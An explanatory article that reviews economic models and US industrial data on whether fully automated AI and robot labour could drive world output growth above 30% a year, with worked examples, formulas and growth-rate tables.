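# Whether machine labour and capital could outgrow human economic output

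## What it would mean for machines to outgrow human output

Explosive growth is growth of world output above 30% a year, about ten times the recent rate. Some economists and AI researchers think that machine labour, meaning work that AI systems and robots do in place of people, could cause it. They reason that factories can produce machines and machines can build more factories, but the supply of human workers can't be manufactured in the same way. Under full automation, machines would do every task that production needs, including making more machines. The workforce could then be manufactured too, and the economy could grow about as fast as its machines could copy themselves. Many other economists accept this reasoning in theory but doubt that such growth will happen in practice, or at least that it will happen soon.

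Herbert Simon, an economist and a pioneer of AI, predicted in 1960 that machines would soon be able to replace all human labour. Trammell and Korinek (2023) note in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of the economics of the subject, that this has not happened so far. US growth has held at roughly 2% a year for 150 years, according to Jones (2026) in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. Computers arrived in the middle of that period without visibly changing the growth rate.

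### How fast, how large and when

"Outgrow" can mean at least three things, and an answer to one of them does not settle the others.

The usual definition is based on how fast output grows. Tom Davidson, who wrote on the question for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, set the 30% threshold with doubling times in mind. World output now doubles every 20 to 30 years, and at 30% a year it would double every two or three. (At a continuous growth rate g, the doubling time is 0.69 divided by g.) Some definitions also require the growth to last. *The Great Inflection?*, a 2023 debate between Clancy and Besiroglu, counted growth as explosive only if it ran at ten times the past century's rate for at least a decade. Matt Clancy, the economist and the doubter of the pair, pointed out that ten years of growth at 20% would raise income per person about as much as ninety years at 2%.

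How large an economy becomes depends on how long growth lasts as well as how fast it is. An economy that grows 30% a year for two years and then stalls has grown explosively, but is only 1.7 times as large as before. If it keeps going for ten years, it is 14 times as large, a gain that takes 89 years at 3%. Physics rules out such growth continuing forever, so the useful question is how far output could climb before land, energy or some other limit stopped it. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, recommend thinking about size before rates. Becoming twice as rich in fifteen years takes growth of only 4.7% a year, while becoming ten times as rich over the same period takes 16.6%. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's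 physical output.

In the literal sense, machines outgrow human output when the output of machines working without people passes that of the economy that still depends on people. When this happens depends on how small the machine sector is at the start and how much faster it grows. It can happen without explosive growth, as a later example shows.

### The terms of the argument

Output is what an economy produces in a year, and gross domestic product (GDP) is its value at market prices. Almost all the money spent on goods and services becomes somebody's income, so output and income are roughly equal. Output can double because people make twice as many things or because they make the same number of things twice as valuable, and past growth has come from both. GDP therefore differs from physical output, which is the amount of goods, materials and energy produced. Trammell (2025) shows in *The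 ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth* that GDP growth can even slow while productive capacity accelerates.

Production uses labour, which is the work people do, and capital, which is the equipment, structures and computers made in earlier production. A robot is capital, even when it does a job that a person used to do.

If an economy produces 100 units a year with 300 units of capital, its capital-output ratio, the capital required for each unit of yearly output, is 3. If people consume 80 units and invest the other 20, the saving rate is 20%. Some capital wears out every year, which economists call depreciation. At 5% a year, depreciation is 15 units, so three-quarters of the investment only replaces worn-out capital. The remaining 5 units add 1.7% to the capital stock. These are round numbers, but they are fairly realistic. Binder puts consumption at about four-fifths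 of output and says that most of the rest replaces worn-out capital.

A factor share is the part of total income that goes to one input. Wages make up the labour share, and the capital share goes to the owners of machines and buildings. In developed countries the capital share has stayed near one third for a long time, which leaves about two thirds for labour.

The most contested term is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input replaces another. If the price of one input falls by 1% relative to another, and buyers respond by using 2% more of it relative to the other, the elasticity is 2. Left and right shoes are perfect complements, with an elasticity of zero, because a left shoe is useless without a right one. Factory-made and handmade goods are substitutes, and Trammell and Korinek observe in a 2020 version of their review for readers outside economics that people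 spent a larger share of their income on factory goods when the Industrial Revolution made them plentiful. If the elasticity is above 1, the plentiful input can keep output rising, but if it is below 1, the scarce input limits output and earns a growing share of income as the other becomes more plentiful.

A short calculation gives an idea of how much hangs on this number. The standard formula with a constant elasticity ε is

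output = [⅓ × K^ρ + ⅔ × L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (ε − 1)/ε,

K is capital and L is labour. When the elasticity of substitution between them is exactly 1, the formula becomes K^⅓ × L^⅔. With one unit of each input, output is 1 and capital earns a third of it. We then multiply the capital and leave the workforce as it is.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output with 2 times the capital | With 10 times | With 100 times |
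|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.20 | 1.43 | 1.49 |
| 1 | 1.26 | 2.15 | 4.64 |
| 2 | 1.30 | 2.96 | 16.0 |
| No limit (perfect substitutes) | 1.33 | 4.0 | 34.0 |

When capital doubles, output differs little between the rows. When capital increases a hundredfold, output rises by about half in one economy and to 34 times its starting level in another. At an elasticity of 0.5, output never exceeds 1.5 times its starting level, however many machines the economy builds.

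### Why labour sets the pace today

Present economies belong in the upper rows. Based on published estimates, Trammell and Korinek take the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour to be at most 1 today. If so, each additional machine per worker adds less output than the one before, and saving alone cannot keep output per person growing at a steady rate.

The two inputs also grow in different ways. A larger economy can build more machines, but its number of workers depends on births and migration. Tamay Besiroglu, the optimist in the debate with Clancy, notes that human biology limits population growth to a mid-single-digit percentage a year at most. According to Binder, extra factories are of little use today because there would be nobody to staff them, and this is a large part of why people consume so much of what the economy makes instead of reinvesting it.

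Rich countries have made each worker more productive. Better tools and methods have raised the effective quantity of labour by about 2% a year since the Industrial Revolution, and capital has grown along with output. Trammell and Korinek argue that innovation took this direction because improving the input that is the bottleneck tends to bring the highest return. On their account, the steady 2% reflects how quickly people learn to get more out of an hour of work, not a limit on how fast production can grow.

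Full automation would move the economy to the lower rows of the table. Each new robot, with the computing to run it, would add to capital and also do the work of a person, so a shortage of workers would no longer hold back investment. In the simplest version, which economists call the AK model, output rises in proportion to the stock of machines. How fast that stock could grow would depend on how much output goes back into machines and how long they take to make. If production still needs people for some essential task, labour will continue to limit output, though perhaps much less than before.

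### A worked example of the crossing

Suppose that producers who need no human labour account for 1% of world output. Everything else, the human economy, grows at 3% a year. That is close to the present pace, since the International Monetary Fund's forecast for 2026 is 3.1%, according to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). With continuous growth rates, the wait until the two are equal is

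years to crossing = ln(human output ÷ machine output) ÷ (machine growth rate − human growth rate).

The human economy starts 99 times as large as the machine sector, so the time machine output takes to overtake human output is the natural logarithm of 99, about 4.6, divided by the gap between the two growth rates. If the machine sector doubles every year, its growth rate is 0.693, the gap is 0.663, and it overtakes the human economy after about 7 years. If it doubles every six years, its rate is 0.1155, the gap is 0.0855, and overtaking takes about 54 years.

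This is arithmetic, not a forecast. It assumes that the machine sector grows at a constant rate from the first day, that the two economies stay separate and that nothing runs out. The two doubling times do have some basis. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, report that the world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double. They tentatively estimate that robots able to build more robots, which nobody has yet built, might double in something like a year with current physical technology. The six-year figure describes machines that people build in factories that people run, so it is a poor guide to how fast robots would multiply if they built each other.

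Most of the disagreement about when machines would outgrow human output is about the growth rate, and much less of it is about how many robots exist at the start. Cutting the machine sector's initial share from 1% to 0.1% moves the fast crossing from 7 years to a little over 10, and the slow one from 54 years to 81.

The fast case would also look unremarkable at first. World growth would rise from 3% to about 4% in the first year, and machines would still produce only 7% of total output after three years. In the slow case, growth never becomes explosive. Total output can never grow faster than the machine sector's 12% a year, and it is growing at about 7% when machine output matches human output. Yet by then the machine sector alone is about five times the size of today's world economy. Machines could therefore outgrow human output even if world growth never reached 30%.

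Binder models a less artificial version in *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 2*. The machine sector starts from nothing, receives a fixed fraction of GDP from investors each year, and reinvests everything it makes. It grows at the maximum self-reproduction rate, the fastest rate an economy can sustain by reinvesting all its output. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1* derives this rate from US industrial data, and it implies a doubling in about a year. If investors put in 13% of GDP, roughly what the US now invests in physical capital, the new sector matches the existing economy in about five years. If they put in 0.1%, it takes about twelve. Investing 130 times less therefore delays this by only about seven years, provided that the self-reproduction rate is right.

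### Four positions

Trammell and Korinek, using growth theory, and Binder, using industrial data, conclude that a fully automated economy could grow very fast. Binder calculates that it could double about once a year. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, expect growth to accelerate only slowly, because "weak links", essential tasks that improve slowly, limit total output even when machines do most other tasks. Moll and Imas accept that explosive growth is possible in theory but think 4–5% a year is a more reasonable baseline for the next ten to fifteen years, because explosive growth would require firms to automate quickly across the whole economy and find buyers for what they made. Others doubt that the models can settle the question. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) treats the pace of automation as an assumption and calls the key elasticity "empirically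 contested", while Clancy questions whether growth models still hold in conditions so far from those they were built to explain.

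## The case from growth theory: workers that can be manufactured

Much of the case for explosive growth fits into a single equation. Trammell and Korinek begin with an economy in which machines can do everything that people do, so that the output of the two simply adds up:

Y = AK + BL.

Y is yearly output, K is capital (robots included) and L is the number of human workers. B is what one worker produces in a year and A is what one unit of capital produces. Because this economy can turn its output into more machines, A is also the number of machines that one machine can build in a year.

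### From the equation to a growth rate

If s is the saving rate and d is the rate of depreciation, the capital stock changes each year by

change in K = s(AK + BL) − dK,

and dividing by K gives its growth rate:

growth of K = sA − d + sBL/K.

The last term comes from human workers, whose output also pays for machines. As K grows and L stays about the same, this term shrinks towards zero. The growth rate of K therefore approaches sA − d, the saving rate times machine productivity, minus depreciation. Output eventually grows at the same rate, because machines produce almost all of it. In this model, unlike in today's economy, each additional machine is as useful as the one before it.

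In an example economy, people produce 90 units a year, 10 machines produce 1 unit each, the saving rate is 20% and depreciation is 5%. In the first year it invests 20 units in 20 new machines and loses half a machine to wear, so it ends with 29.5 machines and output rises by 19.5%. After ten years it has about 406 machines, and the workers' 90 units are 18% of output. After twenty years they are 4%, and growth has settled at a little over 15% a year. The workers still earn as much as they did at the start, but their share of income is approaching zero. Trammell and Korinek compare the arrival of humanoid robots to immigration, in which newcomers with the same skills as the existing population leave wages unchanged once there is enough capital to equip everyone.

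That example assumes A is 1. An economy with a capital-output ratio of 3 gets only a third of a unit of output from each unit of capital. If machines without workers did no better, growth at a saving rate of 20% would be 0.2 × 0.33 − 0.05, or under 2% a year. The world economy would then grow more slowly under full automation than it does now. With the same machines, a saving rate of 60% would give growth of 15%.

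| Yearly output per unit of capital (A) | Growth if people save 20% | 40% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 1.7% | 8.3% | 15% |
| 1 | 15% | 35% | 55% |
| 2 | 35% | 75% | 115% |

In the top row, even an economy that consumed nothing would grow by only about 28% a year. For growth to reach 30% with a saving rate of 20%, A would have to be 1.75, about five times today's average.

### What a machine worker costs

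So automation alone does not determine the growth rate, and today's average is a poor guide to what A would be. The average covers houses and roads as well as factories, and it measures what they yield with people working in them. A robot that builds robots might pay for itself much faster than a house does, but an economy without workers needs extra capital to replace them.

*Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates the cost of that extra capital and gives three reasons to expect explosive growth: the number of AI workers could grow quickly, a workforce that grows with output would make technology advance faster, and a burst of automation could quickly raise output a great deal.

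For the number of AI workers, they start from an estimate that the human brain performs about 10^15 calculations a second. At 2023 prices, they put the computing for one such worker at about $15,000. They use a standard production formula in which labour has a weight of 0.7 and capital 0.3, and let investors split their money between AI workers and ordinary capital. Output then grows by more than 30% a year if

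cost of an AI worker ≤ $150,000 × (saving rate)^(10/7).

At $15,000, a saving rate of about 20%, similar to past rates in Western countries, is enough for 30% growth. In the earlier equation, this means that A is 1.5, ignoring depreciation. The result does not require better technology or cheaper chips. A lag of a few years between investment and new capacity would slow growth only slightly.

The most doubtful number here is the cost of a worker. A higher estimate of the brain's computing, 10^16 calculations a second, raises that cost to $150,000. The economy would then grow by about 6% at a saving rate of 20%, and it would have to invest everything it made to reach 30%. Erdil and Besiroglu also leave out the cost of robot bodies, though they mention industrial robots, such as those for spot welding, that cost around $100,000 each. If every AI worker needed one, their formula would give growth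 of about 7% at the same saving rate. This is probably too pessimistic for a workforce built ten years from now, since plenty of work needs no body and Erdil and Besiroglu expect chips, and perhaps robots, to get much cheaper.

The formula treats depreciation as small, but the price estimate assumes that a chip lasts three years, so about a third of the chips are lost every year. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that with depreciation of around 30%, the saving rate would have to double to 40%, which some East Asian countries have reached.

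A less obvious problem is that the calculation applies the production formula far outside the conditions it describes. In Erdil and Besiroglu's figures, an American worker has about $420,000 of capital to work with. If AI workers cost $15,000 each, the fastest-growing mix of workers and equipment gives each of them about $6,400. The formula has an elasticity of substitution of 1, so extra workers can always make up for missing equipment. If the elasticity were 0.5, an unlimited supply of free workers would only triple the output from each unit of equipment. That would raise A from a third to 1, and growth to 15% a year with a saving rate of 20% and depreciation of 5%. At an elasticity of 0.8, the ceiling on output per unit of equipment would be 81 times today's level, which is too high to matter much.

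### Growth that speeds up

Growth is fast but steady if A is constant, and it accelerates if A rises. If A starts at 1 and rises by 5% a year, with the same saving and depreciation as before, growth is 15% at first, 28% after ten years and 48% after twenty. Trammell and Korinek expect A to rise under full automation because inventors would then gain most by improving machines. A fixed factor such as land would weaken the effect of a rising A, and people might save more or less than today once the return on saving changed.

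In 2001 the economist Robin Hanson calculated, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, what would happen if computers kept getting cheaper and could also do human jobs. In his model, labour has a weight of 0.25 in production, computers 0.02 and all other capital 0.5. These weights add up to less than 1, so doubling every input less than doubles output, which holds growth down. He assumes that general technology improves by 1% a year, the human population grows by 1.5% a year, and the price of computers halves every two years, a continuously compounded fall of 34.7% a year.

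While people do the jobs, output grows by 4.3% a year and doubles every 16 years. Once computers can do them, labour's weight of 0.25 passes to computers, and

growth = (1% + 0.27 × 34.7%) ÷ (1 − 0.5 − 0.27) = 45% a year.

The doubling time falls to 18 months. If work that only humans can do keeps a weight of 0.05, it is 27 months.

Almost all of this growth comes from the falling price of computers. The formula gives growth of 37% a year if prices halve every two and a half years, the pace that Erdil and Besiroglu cite, but only 4.3% if prices stay constant, even after machines have taken over every job. Hanson treats a machine worker as a computer whose whole cost falls at this rate, though a good part of a robot is metal and motors. The model also assumes that new capital is ready for use as soon as it is paid for and never wears out. These assumptions make growth faster, so Hanson is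 only partly right to call the estimate conservative.

Hanson also mentioned a projection from long-run growth trends that the world economy would start doubling every one or two years, with a median date of about 2025. That date has passed, and world growth is still about 3% a year. Hanson said the projection was very uncertain, and the growth model does not depend on it.

Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, makes another argument from long-run trends. World growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% a year to 0.3%, and then only a few hundred to reach 3%. Davidson attributes this to a feedback loop in which more output fed more people, more people had more ideas, and the ideas raised output further. Economists call an input accumulable if more output leads to more of it. Labour was accumulable until about 1880, when people in the leading economies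 began having fewer children as they got richer. Growth then stopped accelerating. Robots that could do any job would make labour accumulable again, since people could use output to build more of them, as they do with other capital.

Such a loop can accelerate because any number of factories can use the same idea at once. Twice the machines and twice the workers can make twice as much with existing designs, so if the designs improve as well, output more than doubles. New ideas do get harder to find. Erdil and Besiroglu show that growth still accelerates if

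capital's exponent + returns to research > 1.

Capital's exponent is the percentage by which output rises when the stock of machines, which here includes the workforce, rises by 1%. If a copied factory makes as much as the original, the exponent is 1. Returns to research are the percentage by which productivity eventually rises when research effort rises by 1%. These returns are estimated at 0.32 for the US economy, so capital's exponent only has to exceed 0.68 for the two to sum to more than 1. Even Hanson's model, which has diminishing returns, has an exponent of 0.77 after automation.

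The most striking evidence Davidson cites is economist Michael Kremer's comparison of five regions that developed in isolation. Their levels of technology in 1500 rank in exactly the same order as their populations in 10,000 BCE, as the loop implies. Two rankings of five have a 1 in 120 chance of matching perfectly at random, but Davidson notes other possible explanations, such as Eurasia's better supply of plants and animals to domesticate. Estimates of ancient output are also very uncertain. Most research on long-run growth explains the data by a one-time change around the Industrial Revolution, which would make the earlier acceleration a weaker precedent.

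Davidson estimated a more than one-in-three chance that robots able to do all human work would lead to explosive growth, and a more than 10% chance of explosive growth this century. Erdil and Besiroglu gave about even odds to widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century. These estimates are personal judgments about how far to trust the models.

Automated research could start a second feedback loop before machines replaced people in production. Capital's exponent in production would then still be about a third, so explosive growth would require returns to research above two thirds, or above 1 if machines are poor substitutes for workers. The estimate for the whole economy is well below that. But Trammell and Korinek report returns above 1 for AI software and about 5 for semiconductors, assuming chipmakers gain nothing from progress in other industries. *When Does Automating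 AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which progress in one field speeds up research in others and higher output pays for more research. Growth in the model becomes explosive when these two effects together outweigh diminishing returns to ideas. In a simple simulation that follows trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and 5% of research elsewhere leads within six years to a singularity, where growth in the model has no upper limit. Trammell and Korinek estimate that Nvidia's chips in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world, if AI software were as capable and efficient as the brain. They add that extra researchers may achieve little if experiments have to be run one after another, in which case growth would stay bounded.

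### How full automation could come about

Most of these models start with machines that can replace people. Trammell and Korinek also ask when anyone would build them. Suppose that a robot able to do everything a worker does is possible but expensive. Firms prefer ordinary equipment at first. As equipment per worker builds up, more of it brings a lower return while wages keep rising, and robots begin to pay once

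capital per worker > cost of a robot worker × α ÷ (1 − α),

where α is the capital share of income. With a share of one third, capital per worker only has to exceed half the cost of the robot. At $420,000 of capital per American worker, such a robot would be worth building at any cost below about $850,000, provided that it lasted as long as other capital and was cheap to run. The obstacle today is that nobody can build it. Trammell and Korinek conclude that if machines can do all work at some cost, however high, rising wages will eventually make them profitable. Rapid progress in AI would bring the date forward.

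If robots could build robots, factories and other capital goods, the capital stock could grow at sA − d even while people still helped to produce consumer goods. If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour in consumer goods were exactly 1, and capital's share there were one third, consumption would grow a third as fast as capital, so a machine stock growing by 30% a year would raise consumption by 10% a year. If the elasticity were lower, human labour would continue to limit consumption. Trammell and Korinek see little sign so far of such a boom in the supply chains for robots and computers.

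Erdil and Besiroglu argue that a burst of automation could produce rapid growth even if people keep some of the tasks. Suppose that AI takes over 90% of tasks and does them in practically unlimited quantity, and that everybody moves to the other 10%. Each remaining task then has ten times as many people on it, and the automated tasks no longer limit output. At an elasticity of 0.5 between tasks, output rises a hundredfold. The growth rate depends on how long this takes, averaging a little over 30% a year over 17 years but under 10% over 50. Erdil and Besiroglu consider this argument less robust than their others, partly because AI would not really be unlimited. If it added only nine times the present input to each task, output could rise at most tenfold.

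In Hanson's model, computers could go from doing 25% of job types to 75% in four years if computer prices halve every two years and growth is already rapid. Automation finishes more slowly in *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026), where AI learns each task from data that economic activity generates. With a fixed amount of capital, the share of tasks that people do falls more and more slowly, because machines remain an expensive way to do the last ones. If the economy can invest in more capital, growth becomes explosive, even when tasks are poor substitutes for one another and capital wears out quickly. That result relies partly on data staying useful forever.

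Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, works out where an economy would end up if computers could do any work with a finite amount of computing power, and computing power grew without limit. Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if output cannot keep growing without more of it, and gives energy production and logistics as possible examples. If only people did some of the bottleneck work, the amount they did would stay fixed while the work done by computers kept expanding. Additional work of the kind people did would become extremely valuable, until it was worth moving computing power to it. Computers would therefore end up doing every kind of bottleneck work, though people may still do some of it alongside them. People may also keep other work that growth does not depend on.

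From then on output is linear in computing power:

output = A × (computing power + the computing power that human work saves) + a limited amount from work left to people.

Here A is the output that each unit of computing power yields. The human contributions are fixed, so in the long run output grows at the same rate as computing power, even without other technical progress. Restrepo cites estimates that the world's computing capacity rose from 10^15 to 10^18 operations a second between 1980 and 2007, or 29% a year. If that continued, output would grow at almost the explosive rate. If computers did research too, growth would be faster by a fixed proportion, which is a third at the usual estimate of returns to research. Growth would not explode, because Restrepo takes the growth of computing power as given, whereas in the models where growth does explode, extra output pays for extra machines.

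Restrepo's model also has no factories or robots separate from computing power. For physical work, Restrepo suggests thinking of computing power as a bundle of computation and energy. But the world's energy supply has never grown at close to 29% a year, so the past growth of computing is weak evidence of how fast such a bundle could grow.

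## The case from industrial data: how fast factories could copy themselves

Growth theory leaves open how many machines a machine can build in a year without human help. Damon Binder, a physicist by training who works at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), tries to estimate this in Part 1 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*. Binder uses US government records of what each industry buys and what equipment it owns to calculate how fast the whole system could reproduce itself without human workers. The doubling time of about a year comes from this calculation, which assumes the production methods of 2017.

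Binder assumes that work is fully automated and that the machines' owners reinvest everything, then calculates how fast the economy could grow. Grilo (2026), in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, thinks Binder has shown that an industrial explosion is possible but has said very little about how likely it is, which seems fair. The automation assumption is a little weaker than it sounds, because the result depends mainly on mines, power stations, factories and building sites. Binder points out that such an economy could grow just as fast even if machines couldn't replace doctors or babysitters.

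### Two industries, worked by hand

A hypothetical economy makes only steel and machines, and needs machines to make both. A machine in a steelworks produces 4 tonnes of steel a year. A machine in a machine shop produces one new machine a year and uses 2 tonnes of steel. One machine in ten wears out every year. Labour is free, and nobody consumes anything.

Suppose 200 machines work in machine shops and 100 in steelworks. Each year the steelworks produce 400 tonnes of steel, enough for the shops to build 200 machines. Thirty machines wear out, so the stock of 300 grows by 170 a year, or 57%. If new machines start work as soon as they are ready, growth compounds continuously and the stock doubles in 1.2 years.

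Growth depends heavily on how the machines are split between the shops and the steelworks. With 100 machines in the shops and 200 in the steelworks, the shops build only 100 machines, the stock grows by 23%, and three-quarters of the steel goes unused. With 280 in the shops and 20 in the steelworks, there is only enough steel for 40 machines, and the stock grows by 3%. Both industries can keep growing at 57% only if two-thirds of the machines are in the shops and one-third are in the steelworks.

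Now suppose that every machine needs a robot to operate it. If a robot takes a fifth as much steel and machine time to build as a machine does, and wears out at the same rate, growth falls from 57% to 46% a year and the doubling time rises to 1.5 years. The machine shops now have to build the labour as well, so its effect on growth depends on how much steel and machine time each robot takes.

### From two industries to 398

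An input-output table is an official account of what each industry buys from every other. Binder combines it with records of capital and does the same bookkeeping for all industries at once:

x = Ax + gBx + Dx.

Here x is a list of the yearly output of every industry, and g is the growth rate. A is a table of what each industry uses up per dollar of output, like the 2 tonnes of steel per machine in the example. It is unrelated to the single number called A in the growth models. B is the stock of equipment and structures that each industry needs per dollar of yearly output. In the example, this was a quarter of a machine for each tonne of steel made per year and one machine for each machine made per year. D is the yearly replacement of worn-out capital. In words, industries use up part of their output, replace worn-out capital with another part, and add the rest to the capital stock. Households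 get nothing, and there is no foreign trade.

The Perron–Frobenius theorem guarantees that, for tables of this kind, there is one mix of industries that can all grow at the same rate, and that no other mix can sustain faster growth. That rate, g, is the maximum self-reproduction rate. In matrix terms, 1/g is the largest eigenvalue of (I − A − D)⁻¹B, and the mix is its eigenvector. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out the theory in the 1930s, the decade when the economist Wassily Leontief developed input-output tables.

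The data on purchases come from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis. Its most recent detailed tables describe 2017 and, in Binder's version, cover 398 industries. The bureau also records what equipment and structures industries own, in about 60 categories, and how fast these assets wear out. Equipment typically loses 10–20% of its value a year, and structures lose 2–4%. Binder adds roads, water systems and public power companies, which private industry relies on but does not own. This raises the total stock from about $27 trillion to $34 trillion.

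The capital data cover only about 70 broad industries, so each of the 398 industries in the purchase data is assigned the average for its group. A chip plant, for example, is assigned the same capital per dollar of output as a company that assembles computers.

The method has done well on smaller questions. In 1945 Leontief used it to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and Binder reports that the projection came within a couple of percentage points. But that was a five-year projection for a fairly familiar economy. Binder's fastest-growing economy looks very different from today's:

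| Industry | Share of output today | Share at maximum growth |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | 4.7% | 19.5% |
| Machinery | 1.1% | 17.1% |
| Primary metals | 0.6% | 6.7% |
| Fabricated metals | 1.0% | 6.4% |
| Electronics | 1.1% | 6.4% |
| Motor vehicles | 1.8% | 6.2% |
| Robots | – | 1.4% |
| Data centres | – | 0.5% |

Prices would change a lot on the way to such an economy, so the exact shares mean little. But machinery's share would be around 16 times what it is now, and the calculation assumes that making a dollar's worth of machinery would still take the same inputs.

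### The price of a workforce

Binder assumes that humanoid robots replace physical workers. This should overstate the cost, because special-purpose machines would often be cheaper (a self-driving van makes more sense than a robot driver). The central estimate for a robot body is $30,000. Working around the clock, one robot does the work of about four people. At $30 an hour, this work is worth about $260,000 a year, so the robot pays for itself in about six weeks.

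Every machine worker, physical or not, also needs computing. Like Erdil and Besiroglu, Binder assumes that matching the human brain takes 10^15 calculations a second, which Joe Carlsmith judged in 2020 to be probably enough. A server with eight AI chips performs about 30 times that many and costs about $275,000, or $425,000 with its share of the building, cooling and power supply. People work only about 2,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year, so a server running continuously can replace about 130 of them. That comes to about $3,300 per worker replaced, less than three weeks' pay at the $70,000 a year that Binder assumes.

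Erdil and Besiroglu estimated $15,000. The two estimates are closer than they look because Binder also puts the cost of computing equivalent to one brain at about $14,000, but divides it among the roughly four people whose working hours the computer covers.

The other major assumption is how many hours the existing plant runs. Many factories work a single shift, and US building firms average about 40 hours a week. If robots staffed them day and night, the same buildings and equipment would produce more. Binder calculates growth at four levels of plant use, based largely on a Census Bureau survey in which manufacturers report how much they could produce. The table gives the growth rate at each level, with the doubling time in brackets.

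| Use of plant | Free labour | Central costs | Robots and computing cost ten times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| As today | 0.61 (1.1 years) | 0.56 (1.2) | 0.33 (2.1) |
| Full production on existing shifts | 0.77 (0.9) | 0.72 (1.0) | 0.42 (1.7) |
| Round the clock, with normal stoppages | 0.85 (0.8) | 0.79 (0.9) | 0.46 (1.5) |
| Every hour of the week, no stoppages | 1.38 (0.5) | 1.26 (0.6) | 0.69 (1.0) |

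These are continuous rates, so a rate of 0.56 raises output by 75% over a year, and the 30% threshold for explosive growth corresponds to a rate of 0.26. Binder expects a robot economy to fall between the last two rows, because robots could do maintenance and change tools faster than people, but equipment would still have to cool down and cutting tools would still wear out.

Heavier use might also wear equipment out faster. The official depreciation rates depend on age, not hours of use, and Binder keeps them unchanged. If wear rose in proportion to output, growth would be about 2.5 percentage points lower in the third row and 9 points lower in the last. Both reductions are small relative to the growth rates in those rows.

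At central costs, replacing the workforce hardly slows growth, and the main limit is the time that factories and equipment take to produce their own value in new capital. A tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips lowers growth by about 40% in the table, although Binder wrote in the August 2026 article that it would not affect the growth rate significantly. Carlsmith's plausible range for the computing power needed to match the brain covers four orders of magnitude, so the true figure could be more than ten times the central one. If the pattern in the table continues, a hundredfold increase in the cost of both robots and computing would stretch the doubling time to roughly eight years, even with plants running round the clock. That is a rough extrapolation, and the price of computing is falling fast enough that such costs probably wouldn't last.

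### Construction time and the final range

A half-built factory ties up steel and machinery without producing anything. This matters little when the economy grows at 3%, but an economy that doubles every ten months gives up more than a doubling on anything it commits to a project for two years. In an economy with one product, where growth would be r if new capital were ready at once, a delay of T years reduces growth to the g that solves

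g = r × e^(−gT).

If r is 0.8, a six-month delay reduces growth to 0.59, and a two-year delay reduces it to 0.38. Delays also limit the gains from better machines. With a two-year delay, doubling r to 1.6 raises growth only from 0.38 to 0.54.

Binder gives structures and equipment different delays. Each delay is the average time a piece of capital waits before it starts producing, which is about half the construction time because builders use some materials on the first day and others on the last. If plants run round the clock and equipment is delayed by about five weeks, an average wait of six months for structures gives a growth rate of 0.66 per year, and a wait of two years gives 0.48. Even with the two-year wait, which implies four years of construction, the economy doubles in 17 months.

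A six-month wait corresponds to factories that take a year to build. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for the research group Epoch AI, finds that new factories in China usually take 10 to 12 months and can take as little as 6 to 9. In most Western countries they take two years or more. Binder's assumption therefore requires building factories only as fast as China already builds them, though power stations and mines may well take longer.

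Binder's final figures use the central labour costs, a six-month wait for structures and a one-month wait for equipment. They also double the capital needed for mining and fuel, to allow for poorer deposits and the move away from fossil fuels. The resulting growth rate is 0.59 a year with plants running round the clock (a doubling every 14 months) and 0.95 with no stoppages at all (a doubling every 9 months). With plants used as they are today, it would be 0.45, a doubling in about a year and a half. People's consumption would lower all of these rates.

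Binder does not report what happens when robots and computing cost ten times as much and these other costs apply too. If mining and delays reduced growth in the same proportion as in the central case, growth would be about 0.27 with plants used as they are today, almost exactly at the explosive threshold. So growth would still be explosive under quite pessimistic assumptions about the physical inputs, but only by a small margin in the worst combination.

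US industry is fairly typical in how fast it could reproduce its capital. Binder repeated the free-labour calculation for 18 member countries of the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, using coarser tables of 45 industries. Ireland and the United Kingdom had higher rates than the rest, which Binder attributes to problems with the data. The other sixteen range from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France and average 0.54, the same as the US figure at this level of detail. The comparison can't reveal errors that the countries' accounts share, and it leaves out China, for which Binder found no reliable data. Binder expects China's rate to be somewhat higher, because its industry uses more labour and less equipment.

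### Getting there from today's economy

An economy that already had the right mix of industries would double every year or so. Ours makes far too little machinery and metal to have that mix, and the two-industry example can show how much this matters.

Suppose the economy also has consumer-goods factories with 240 machines, and keeps them running at a constant level. The steelworks and machine shops have 60 machines between them, in the right proportions. They build 40 machines a year, but 30 of these replace worn-out ones, so the total stock of 300 grows by 3.3% a year. Then free machine labour becomes available, and every additional machine goes to the steelworks and machine shops. The total stock takes 5.1 years to double, 1.9 years to double again and 1.5 years to double a third time. The first doubling is slow because the industries that build machines start small and most of their output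 replaces worn-out machines.

Binder's transition model covers 71 US industries and finds the fastest route to the maximum-growth mix of industries while holding consumption and net exports at their present levels. The machinery and metals industries double within months because they are small today and the rest of the economy can supply what they need. Energy is the slowest of the industries that matter for growth. It is already a large part of the economy, so there is less spare capacity elsewhere to redirect to it, and power stations need a lot of capital for each unit of output. Because everything else uses energy, Binder treats it as the best single measure of the economy's physical size.

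With plants running round the clock and no construction delays, energy output doubles after 2.4 years and again 1.4 years later. Realistic delays lengthen the first doubling to about 4 years. If half of output goes to investment and new capital takes half a year to become useful, the two doublings take 4.3 and 2.3 years. Binder summarises the result as electricity generation doubling in about four years and again in another two.

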